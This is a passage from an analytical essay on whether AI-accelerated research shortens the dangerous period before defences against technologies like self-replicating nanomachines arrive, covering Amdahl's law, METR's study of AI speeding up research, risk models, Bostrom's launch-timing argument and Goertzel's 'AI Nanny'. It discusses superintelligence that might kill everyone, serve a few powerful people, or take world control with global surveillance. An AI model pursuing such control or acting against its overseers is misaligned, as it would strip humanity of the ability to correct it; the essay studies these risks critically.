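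They also reply that overall progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics did not advance at all, mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy parts of biology might together make a century's worth of progress. This may be true of technology as a whole, but no one can predict from an average when a particular weapon or vaccine will arrive. For example, if nanotechnologists are held up by microscope tips that keep breaking, a century of progress in mathematics would be of little use to them.

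MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that the acceleration would be uneven. They expect the fastest progress where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, and slower progress where experiments are expensive or take a long time, as in drug development. People would speed up least. To illustrate this, they imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At ten times the historical pace, the bombing of Hiroshima would have come three months after the launch of the Manhattan Project.

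Physical work could eventually speed up as well. Suppose an automated factory can build another in two years, and three-quarters of the factories are always doing so. Their number would double about every two and a half years. The authors think growth could get much faster than that, because fruit flies are complicated machines and can double their total mass in less than a week. If the authors are right, the part of the work that Amdahl's law treats as fixed would begin to shrink. But people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots, so physical work would probably speed up some time after thinking does.

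### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower change, with the large economic effects taking decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through society. They intend their argument to hold even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because the later stages take place among people and organisations.

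AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, as better driving produced better data and better data improved the driving, but this took more than two decades. The cars took longer because a car has to be fairly safe before its makers can let it practise on a busy road, whereas a chess program can lose a million games without hurting anyone.

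Testing in advance can also miss the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate during development but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Faster thinking might have exposed that mistake, but it would help less with knowledge that nobody has written down or questions that researchers can answer only by experimenting on people.

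Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power made little difference to productivity figures. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and reorganise their workers before electricity made them more productive.

AI companies have adopted AI much faster than this. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote a few per cent of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. But unlike hospitals and vaccine factories, these companies do most of their work on computers, know the technology better than anyone, and can usually undo a mistake in software.

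Slow adoption delays the harm from dangerous technologies less than it delays the economic benefits of new inventions. Electricity changed the economy only after thousands of owners had rebuilt their factories, but a weapon can do harm once a single group has built and used it. A group working in secret does not wait for a regulator's approval. It still has to find out whether its weapon works, so the limits on experiments apply to attackers too. Slow adoption mostly holds back defences, which often protect people only after many organisations have installed or distributed them.

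### What faster thinking has done for AI research

People have come closest to measuring this effect in AI research. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the team reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

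The factor of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the team found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different cause in the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited that to AI assistance then, because the AI agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's models show a single speed-up of similar size in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit from reasoning training a year later. Lorica reports that METR itself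 thought factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about why the fast pace has continued, and the material Anthropic removed includes METR's evidence on that point.

If METR is right, the researchers' work must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates the speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI models get better through larger training runs and better algorithms. Because training runs were not growing faster, algorithms had to improve two to three times faster to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times.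 Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at about ten. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put the figure at about 12.

Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the rest of the world, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring, however many people it hired.

Amdahl's law can also produce a doubling of the pace when thinking becomes ten times faster. Thinking would then account for about 56% of the work, and the pace could never exceed 2.25 times the original. Cotra's model has no such ceiling, because researchers can partly make up for scarce computing power by running better experiments. In that model, making researchers a hundred times faster would at first make algorithms improve ten times faster. For forecasts of the next few years, the choice between these models matters more than whether the present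 speed-up is 1.4 or 2.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast, changed its predictions sharply after METR's report. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI systems that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had made only slight changes. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI system able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, who had expected such a system soonest, had until then given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

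These forecasts depend heavily on METR's estimate, so they are not independent evidence that AI is speeding up research. If nostalgebraist's explanation were right, the group would have to reverse much of the November change.

Chan and colleagues examine whether, once AI systems did all AI research, the growth in AI labour would outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Historical data from three areas of AI research suggest that it would. If nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks. But a large training run can now take three months or more, so developers would need ways to avoid that delay, such as repeatedly improving a model they had already trained.

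Chan and colleagues are more cautious about other technologies. They accept that even superhuman AI systems might not speed up the development of these technologies much, because scientists would still have to run experiments, arrange supplies of specialised materials and comply with regulations. An AI agent working on AI can change a program and soon see whether it improved, but progress in biology may depend much more on experiments that are slower, more expensive and harder to interpret.

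## Whether faster progress shortens the dangerous period

If AI speeds up invention in general, dangerous technologies and the defences against them will both arrive sooner. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom ranked the misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of human extinction, and argued that the world would be safer on balance if superintelligence came first and sped up both the dangerous technologies and the defences.

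### Bostrom's case for superintelligence first

Bostrom started from the premise that a destructive replicator would be easier to develop than an active shield. This is plausible, since a replicator only has to survive and copy itself in nature, while a shield has to stop every such machine anywhere on Earth. But he did not try to prove it, and later in the paper he listed how much harder the shield would be as one of the questions that anyone estimating the risk would have to answer.

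If Bostrom was right, a period of vulnerability would follow, and he expected it to be very hard to manage. Nanotechnology would have great commercial value, and its makers would need neither rare materials nor large factories, so some people would evade a ban. If replicators could spread in the wild, a single breach of the ban could destroy humanity. Bostrom thought this danger could justify, as a last resort, a pre-emptive attack on a country that kept developing the technology without adequate controls.

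He wrote that a superintelligence would make "the progress curve for nanotechnology much steeper" and so shorten the wait for a defence. Suppose that at the human pace a replicator takes 30 years to develop and a shield against it takes 50, leaving the world defenceless for 20 years. If all the work goes ten times faster, the replicator arrives after three years and the shield after five. The replicator comes 27 years sooner, but the defenceless period shrinks to two years.

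Superintelligence has dangers of its own, but Bostrom thought that people would have to face them at some point "no matter what". If superintelligence came first, it would help with nanotechnology, while developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was uploading, which means copying human brains into software. Some people might want to reach superintelligence this way, and nanotechnology would make it much easier.

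As a general policy, he advocated differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In biology, for example, he wanted to increase research on vaccines and detectors and delay biological weapons as long as possible. He favoured speeding up superintelligence because he expected it to help against many dangers at once. In a footnote he conceded that greater intelligence also makes evil people better at getting what they want.

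The weakest step is the assumption that faster progress shrinks the gap between the replicator and the shield. It does if all the work speeds up equally, but a planet-wide shield would need a lot of construction, which faster thinking may not speed up. Suppose that without AI the replicator takes 30 years, with no construction, and the shield takes 50, including 10 years of construction at a fixed pace. With thinking ten times faster, the replicator arrives after three years and the shield after 14, so the gap is 11 years instead of the two it would be if construction sped up too. If construction takes 25 of the 50 years, the gap is more than 24 years, which is longer than the 20 years without AI.

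In this example, faster thinking lengthens the gap whenever construction takes longer than the original 20-year gap, whatever the speed-up factor. Bostrom's argument therefore works best if superintelligence speeds up building as well as design, or if people can start building the defence before anyone has the weapon.

### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom made a more general version of the argument in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes two kinds of risk. State risk builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, as with the risk of nuclear war in a world full of nuclear weapons. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls "step risk", comes from passing through a change, however long the change takes. Goff (2025) describes it as a risk that comes from inventing a technology and disappears once the technology is established. For example, some people feared that the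 first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and testing the bomb more quickly would not have reduced that risk.

A superintelligence that worked as intended could reduce many state risks. Bostrom expected it to nearly eliminate risks from nature, such as asteroid impacts and natural pandemics, and to help with dangers that people create. The order in which technologies arrive therefore affects how many dangers humanity faces without its help. Suppose nanotechnology, engineered disease and superintelligence each carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. If superintelligence comes last, humanity has about a 73% chance of surviving all three. If it comes first and removes the other two risks, the chance of survival is 90%.

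But the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence may depend on when it arrives, because researchers need time to learn how to make it safe. By 2014 Bostrom gave this point more weight. According to the reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 27*, he judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the transition risk from AI. This was a large part of why he thought faster progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable.

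The same notes include an objection from a reader, Kenzi Amodei, based on the "Great Filter". Astronomers have seen no sign of other civilisations, so something may stop nearly all of them before they spread through space. If this usually happens before a civilisation builds superintelligence, waiting is more dangerous than Bostrom thought. Misaligned superintelligence fits poorly as the filter, because such a system might spread through space and be visible. But Bostrom had pointed out in 2002 that the filter may lie in the distant past, for example in the origin of life or of complex cells. In that case, the absence of visible civilisations is no evidence that the next century is dangerous.

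### How much speed has to help

A simple model makes the disagreement more exact. Let h be the hazard, meaning the chance of catastrophe per year during the period of vulnerability, and let T be the length of the period in years. If the hazard is constant, then

risk = 1 − exp(−hT)

where exp(−hT) is the chance of getting through the whole period safely. With a hazard of 2% and a period of 20 years, the risk is 33%.

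Now suppose that progress goes k times faster, so the period lasts only T/k years. The same AI systems may also make each year more dangerous, so let m be the number by which they multiply the hazard. The risk becomes

risk = 1 − exp(−hT × m/k)

and it falls only if m is smaller than k.

| Speed of progress (k) | Hazard multiplied by (m) | Length of period | Risk over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
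| 1 | 1 | 20 years | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 2 years | 4% |
| 10 | 10 | 2 years | 33% |
| 10 | 20 | 2 years | 55% |

The value of m depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from something AI does not affect, such as an old weapon going off by accident, m is close to 1 and the world keeps almost all the benefit of the shorter period. If it comes from groups trying to build replicators, AI may let each group make ten attempts in the time it used to need for one. Then m is also 10, and the world faces as many attempts in two years as it would have in 20. If AI also lets many more groups try, m is larger still. If AI helps the authorities catch these groups, m is smaller, but which side AI helps more depends on the details of attack and defence.

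Construction time also reduces the benefit. If 15 of the 20 years are spent on thinking and five on construction, making the thinking ten times faster cuts the period to six and a half years. If the hazard stays the same, the risk falls to 12%. But because the period is about a third as long as before, a roughly threefold rise in the hazard would cancel the gain.

Superintelligence also brings its own transition risk. Call it q, and suppose that developing superintelligence is what makes progress faster. Humanity now has to survive both the arrival of superintelligence and the shortened period, so

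total risk = 1 − (1 − q) × exp(−hT × m/k)

In the table's best case, progress is ten times faster and the hazard stays the same, and the gain disappears when q reaches 30%. If progress is equally fast but AI makes each year five times more dangerous, the gain disappears at 18%. If m equals k, there is no gain to lose, so any transition risk makes things worse.

Those break-even figures assume that the alternative is never building superintelligence. If people will build it eventually, as Bostrom expected, the comparison is between building it early and late. Suppose that 20 years of safety research would reduce q to 10%. Waiting then means surviving a 33% risk followed by a 10% risk, for a total risk of 40%. In the best case for speed, building superintelligence early is better if q is below 37% at that point.

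The answer depends most on the annual hazard. If the hazard is 0.1% a year instead of 2%, the risk over 20 years is only 2%. Someone choosing between superintelligence now and no superintelligence at all should then reject a transition risk of more than about 1.8%, even if progress is ten times faster and no year becomes more dangerous. People who agree on how risky superintelligence is can therefore disagree about whether to hurry, because they disagree about how dangerous the world is without it.

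### An economic model of growth and survival

The hazard will not really stay constant, since each new technology can raise or lower it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let it vary with the level of technology, A. They define cumulative risk as the hazard added up over all future time, and the chance that civilisation survives is exp(−cumulative risk), as in the simple model. They then do the same sum over levels of technology instead of over years:

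cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard at level A, and dA/dt is the rate at which technology advances. The world passes through each level once. Since the rate of advance is in the denominator, passing through a level faster means less risk at that level. This holds even while the hazard is rising, so people living through an acceleration might see the world become more dangerous even though its long-run prospects had improved.

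Speeding up can help only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough that its sum over all time is finite. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain eventually. In this model that is also true if progress stops, because any constant hazard above zero adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, it would presumably fail to survive one of them.

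To explain why the hazard might fall, the paper adds a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and staying alive becomes more valuable to them, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve" by analogy with pollution that rises and then falls as a country grows richer. In the model, civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption drops quickly enough, which the economic evidence supports, according to the paper. The model also assumes that at any level of technology people could lower the hazard by spending all further gains on safety.

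In an illustrative version of the model, the hazard is now about 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years. Civilisation's chance of survival from today is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, because it removes ten years of exposure to a fairly small hazard. Even where everything in the model favours acceleration, a ten-year gain would not justify a transition risk of much more than 1%.

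An earlier version of the model met two objections. According to the forum post *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that it tied existential risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the 2024 version avoids this criticism, and its hazard does rise directly with technology. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. This objection still applies to the 2024 model because it has a single planner and no rivals.

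The paper gives several conditions that would reverse its result. One is that technology speeds up but safety work does not. In its example, the hazard is the technology level multiplied by a safety factor that depends only on time, shrinking as 1/(1 + t)² after t years. If technology grows roughly as the square root of time, cumulative risk is finite and civilisation may survive. If technology grows roughly as time to the power 1.5 and the safety factor shrinks no faster than before, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero.

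This case is probably the closest of theirs to what AI would do. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to speed up least, and many safety measures depend on people agreeing to laws, inspecting laboratories and installing equipment. The reassuring result applies when all of this happens sooner, along with the technology.

The result can also fail if the danger comes from the act of developing technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the hazard as proportional to the rate of progress raised to a power, ζ. If progress goes k times faster, the hazard is multiplied by k^ζ, while the time spent at each level falls by a factor of k. If policy doesn't respond, faster progress lowers the total risk when ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged when ζ equals 1, and raises it when ζ is above 1. This is the same as comparing m with k. With k = 10, a ζ of 1.3 multiplies the hazard by about 20, which gives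 the 55% in the table above.

If ζ is 1, each dangerous experiment has a fixed chance of disaster, so doing the experiments sooner does not change the overall odds. Stopping altogether would still avoid the risk from the remaining experiments. A ζ above 1 seems reasonable if experiments interfere with one another or if hurried people make more mistakes. A good planner could make acceleration safe at higher values of ζ, but this result depends partly on the model's assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases can do that, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

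Policy may also be much worse than Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far less on preventing such catastrophes than even ordinary concern for their own citizens would justify. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower progress safer. They also see no reason in their model to oppose regulation, since one of the main ways growth reduces risk in it is by bringing strict regulation sooner.

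The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. However, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article for business readers, there can be a limit to how fast the safest path goes if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The article itself concludes more simply that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun," but nothing in the model supports that as a general rule. The safest speed could be higher or lower than the present one, depending on values that nobody has measured.

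### The nanotechnological war of 2015

Yudkowsky acted on an early version of the argument. In a March 1999 post to a mailing list about future technology, quoted in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999), he gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it". He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, possibly as early as 2003. He thought the most realistic date for a "seed AI", a system that would improve itself until it far surpassed people, was 2020, but that his own project might build one by 2006.

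Den Otter suggested building a spacecraft to escape the danger. Yudkowsky (1999) replied that there was effectively no chance of some people being saved while others died. He wanted to build the AI before more destructive technologies arrived. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for completing the project because he thought this was probably the deadline. He accepted that AI and nanotechnology might both develop more slowly, but did not think anyone could count on this.

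*Major Technologies*, a mailing-list post from January 1999, made a similar argument. It predicted that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive, and that someone would turn the Earth into grey goo after well-meaning researchers published their results. It therefore argued that people should try to build a seed AI as soon as nanotechnology could produce powerful enough computers.

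No such war took place. Humanity's survival is weaker evidence against the forecast than it seems, because nobody would be around to notice if the forecast had come true. For this reason, Bostrom warned in 2002 against treating past survival as proof of safety. But Yudkowsky also expected the technology itself. More than a decade after 2015, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, and luck in avoiding wars doesn't explain that.

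His estimate affected how much danger from AI he was willing to accept. A 70% chance of destruction spread evenly over the 16 years to 2015 is a hazard of about 7.5% a year. By that estimate, an AI system with a 60% chance of killing everyone would still improve humanity's chances of survival if it removed the other danger. Yudkowsky drew much the same conclusion at the time, and said this was why he was not picky about what kind of superhuman intelligence he would accept. If his project had succeeded on schedule, humanity might have taken a very large transition risk to escape a state risk that barely existed.

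He has since come to the opposite view. With Nate Soares, he now argues that nations should enforce a global ban on advanced AI.

A later parody on an internet forum took the 1999 reasoning further. Its writer supposed that 10^52 people might live in the future and that rushing to build friendly AI had a one in 10^40 chance of saving them, which gives an expected trillion lives saved. At $3,000 a life, the writer concluded, the world should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion. The writer offered to do the job for $1 million a year.

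The parody is a fair criticism of multiplying tiny, invented probabilities by huge numbers of people. Bostrom's argument about the order of arrival avoids that step because it compares two substantial risks to the same people. But it still depends on a reasonable estimate of the hazard, and a well-informed enthusiast got that estimate badly wrong in 1999.

### When to launch a superintelligence

Bostrom (2026) returned to the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this time considering only the interests of people alive now, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. For them, the largest state risk is ordinary death, since about 170,000 people die each day. He compared building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it.

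His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. If p is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching immediately gives an expected (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if p is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, p would have to be below 33%.

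He then allowed for waiting while researchers make the system safer. A person with an average of 40 years left to live has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work reduces the risk of a disastrous launch by enough to make up for the deaths during that year. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to about 19%. The best wait is therefore eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine and a half years if it starts at 50%.

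Faster safety work does not always lengthen the wait. If it removes half of the remaining risk each year, the balance point drops to about 3%, but a risk that starts at 50% falls to that level in just under four years. If safety work achieves almost nothing, there is little reason to wait. The wait is longest when the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow but still useful.

These results depend heavily on counting ordinary deaths as a harm of waiting. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would count only the hazard of extinction. If that hazard is 0.1% a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, and safety work still removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the balance point is just under 1%. Starting from a 20% risk, the best wait is then 29 years instead of eight months. If the hazard is 2% a year, the best wait is about two years. So the person-affecting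 view favors much more haste than concern for survival does, unless the world is already very dangerous.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop a system capable of superintelligence quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. He summed up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It comes from a version of the model in which safety research goes fastest just after developers have such a system, because they can study it and use it to help with the research. He supposed that safety progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, stay fast for about a year, and then slow down.

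This is more cautious than his 2002 advice, which did not include a pause, but it relies on rates of safety progress that he assumed rather than measured. If safety research went no faster once researchers had the system, the case for building it quickly would be weaker. The plan also works only if researchers could study such a system safely before release, which depends partly on what the system would choose to do.

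Many readers rejected the premise. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected that Bostrom had left out future generations and said nothing about consent. He thought most people would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wanted a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. He also complained that Bostrom could promote a reckless policy and then, if challenged, say he had only been exploring one moral view.

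In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argued that counting healthy years of life leaves out other things many people alive now want, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that its implications were worth working out. He added that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

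That may describe governments fairly, but it does not support the 97% figure. The same calculation would justify killing 97% of people today so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years each instead of 40. Few of the people whose interests the model is supposed to represent would agree to that.

Other commenters said that Bostrom had left out important possibilities. A superintelligence might obey a few powerful people who kept everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death and would make a risky launch less attractive. Medicine might also extend people's lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. He suggested that AI short of superintelligence might help produce that progress, which he saw as another reason for any pause to come late.

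A late pause may be hard to arrange. Bostrom warned that a badly designed one could move the work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, and would prolong the world's exposure to dangers from existing AI. He found it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimated that the leader in early 2026 was only a few months ahead, while some of the pauses that were optimal in his model lasted years.

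## How fast agents might handle a hazardous technology differently from human institutions

A pause lasting years would depend on people agreeing to it, and people have often been slow to agree on rules for a dangerous technology. The cases of recombinant DNA, nuclear weapons and mirror-image bacteria suggest how long agreement takes and how little of that time people spend thinking.

### How long people have taken

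Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In June 1971, biologists at a conference at Cold Spring Harbor worried about the biochemist Paul Berg's plans to use a monkey virus to carry foreign genes into animal cells, according to the review *Promoting biotechnology applications in China through effective biosafety education and communication*. Berg lectured on his work in Sicily later that summer. In an interview quoted in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, he recalled that about eighty people sat up until midnight drinking beer and discussing the hazards.

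The first rule came three years later. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a letter that Berg and other scientists published in July 1974, asking researchers to postpone experiments that gave bacteria resistance genes their species did not already have, or that joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health issued the guidelines in July 1976, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

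Part of the delay came from ignorance. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that most of the early experiments were done by biochemists, who had less practice than microbiologists in managing biological risks. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalls fears of new plagues and irreversible environmental damage, and nobody yet had the evidence to judge how reasonable those fears were. Organising people also took time. Seven months passed between the letter and the meeting, and another 17 before the official guidelines appeared.

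International limits on nuclear weapons took much longer. In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, a group of scientists in Chicago led by James Franck warned the US government of a nuclear arms race. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy a year later. It wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. The nuclear powers stopped testing voluntarily in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. Apart from a 1959 treaty banning nuclear explosions in Antarctica, the first binding international limit was the test ban of August 1963. It allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

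The third hazard, mirror bacteria, does not exist yet. Many molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life mostly uses one. A mirror bacterium would use the other. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the organisms that normally eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, reports that 38 scientists warned of the danger in December 2024 and that the international scientific community took up the question.

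Agreement that mirror life is dangerous has not quickly produced rules. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" on this, but reports that preventing mirror life is proving difficult. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions in June 2026. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still described the policy discussions as emerging.

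One likely reason is that the danger seems distant, since Glickstein thinks scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Another is that mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, so regulators have to decide where useful research should stop. Existing rules may not help much, because scientists might build the first mirror bacterium as a synthetic cell. *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* (Tucholski, 2026) argues that oversight based on particular organisms or DNA sequences fits synthetic cells badly, because these range from chemical assemblies that cannot reproduce to cells with a full genome.

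| Hazard | Early warning | First voluntary limit | First official limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | June 1971 | July 1974 (3 years) | July 1976 (5 years) |
| Nuclear weapons (testing) | June 1945 | Late 1958 (13 years) | August 1963 (18 years) |
| Mirror bacteria | December 2024 | Scientists calling for limits, June 2026 | Policy discussions emerging, November 2026 |

### What speed changes by itself

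A faster agent can deliberate more each day and react sooner, which could be decisive against self-replicating machines. If a leaked batch doubled at the rate Drexler proposed for his production systems, an agent that responded after an hour would face about 1.3 times the original number of machines, while one that responded after a day would face about 400 times the original number. Both agents would still need a weapon or barrier that worked against the machines.

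Faster thinking would have helped nuclear negotiations less. American officials had a plan for international control ten months after Hiroshima, but the test ban took another 17 years, largely because neither side would rely on promises it could not verify. Thinking a hundred times faster might have helped both sides find better ways to verify compliance, but they would also have found more ways to cheat.

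The number of decision-makers also matters. Suppose 20 laboratories each decide independently whether a replicator experiment is safe, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If better thinking cuts each laboratory's chance of a mistake to 1%, the combined chance falls to 18%. A single laboratory with the original 5% chance would still be safer.

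Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, sorted safety plans by how many people have to cooperate. One group can carry out a local plan, a majoritarian plan needs most people, and a unanimous plan fails if anyone refuses. In his view, speeding up a desirable technology is a local plan, slowing a dangerous one is majoritarian, and stopping it altogether tends to be unanimous. Fast thinking helps most with local plans, because the group does not have to wait for others to agree.

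A fast agent may also run out of things to learn from the evidence it has. If a containment system for replicators passes ten tests out of ten, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Studying those ten results for a thousand subjective years would not change that figure. The agent would need about 300 successful tests in a row to bring the upper bound below 1%. Understanding the design might let it rule out some failures without testing, but only if its theory is right, and careful simulations of the diamond-building tools disagreed about whether the tools would work.

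A fast agent that has to decide after ten tests takes much the same gamble as a slow one, only sooner. In 1974, a fast committee could have reviewed all the available evidence on recombinant DNA in an afternoon and still not known whether the new bacteria were dangerous. Later research reassured most scientists, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed its guidelines. The 1974 moratorium was a good decision partly because scientists could reverse it when they knew more, whereas a fast agent that released a replicator could not reverse the release.

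### One aligned superintelligence in charge

An aligned superintelligence with the authority to act would avoid most of the delays in the three histories, because it would not have to persuade a rival or wait for a committee to meet. It could design a shield against replicators, supervise every laboratory able to make them, and start responding to a leak within minutes.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed something similar in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He argued that people were becoming able to do more damage with less money and skill, while government regulators were too slow to keep up. His "AI Nanny" would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would control a huge number of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance. Its programming would strongly discourage it from changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence.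 It would help to end disease and scarcity, prevent technologies that threatened its work, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel chose 200 years for convenience. His plan uses a fast system to give people time to work out, at their own pace, how to create a much more powerful AI safely. The abstract of his later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for an AI Nanny that holds off such an AI permanently.

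The system would also avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand. But if replicators had just leaked, it would have to predict people's views instead of holding a vote, and people would find out afterwards whether it was right. Goertzel wanted it to stay open to suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals, though he admitted that it might misunderstand this instruction too.

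According to *Nanny AI*, a reference page on an internet forum, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a safe superintelligence. Goertzel considered the Nanny much easier because it would not have to keep its goals intact while repeatedly redesigning itself. That is a reasonable reply about self-modification, but the designers would still have to describe what they wanted accurately enough to trust the system with power over the whole world. A mistake would take effect everywhere, and nobody else would have the power to correct it.

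Goertzel accepted that putting the Nanny in charge would take either unusual cooperation among the most powerful governments or one party acting without everyone else's permission. By 2015 he had moved away from central control. In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he described proposals such as United Nations control of AI research as largely unrealistic or dangerous, and preferred broad, open development.

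### Fast advisers to slow institutions

Governments could instead keep making the decisions themselves, with fast AI systems as advisers. These systems could read every research proposal that might lead to replicators, compare possible rules and draft a treaty overnight. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring new weapons of mass destruction, but also opportunities for better collective decision-making.

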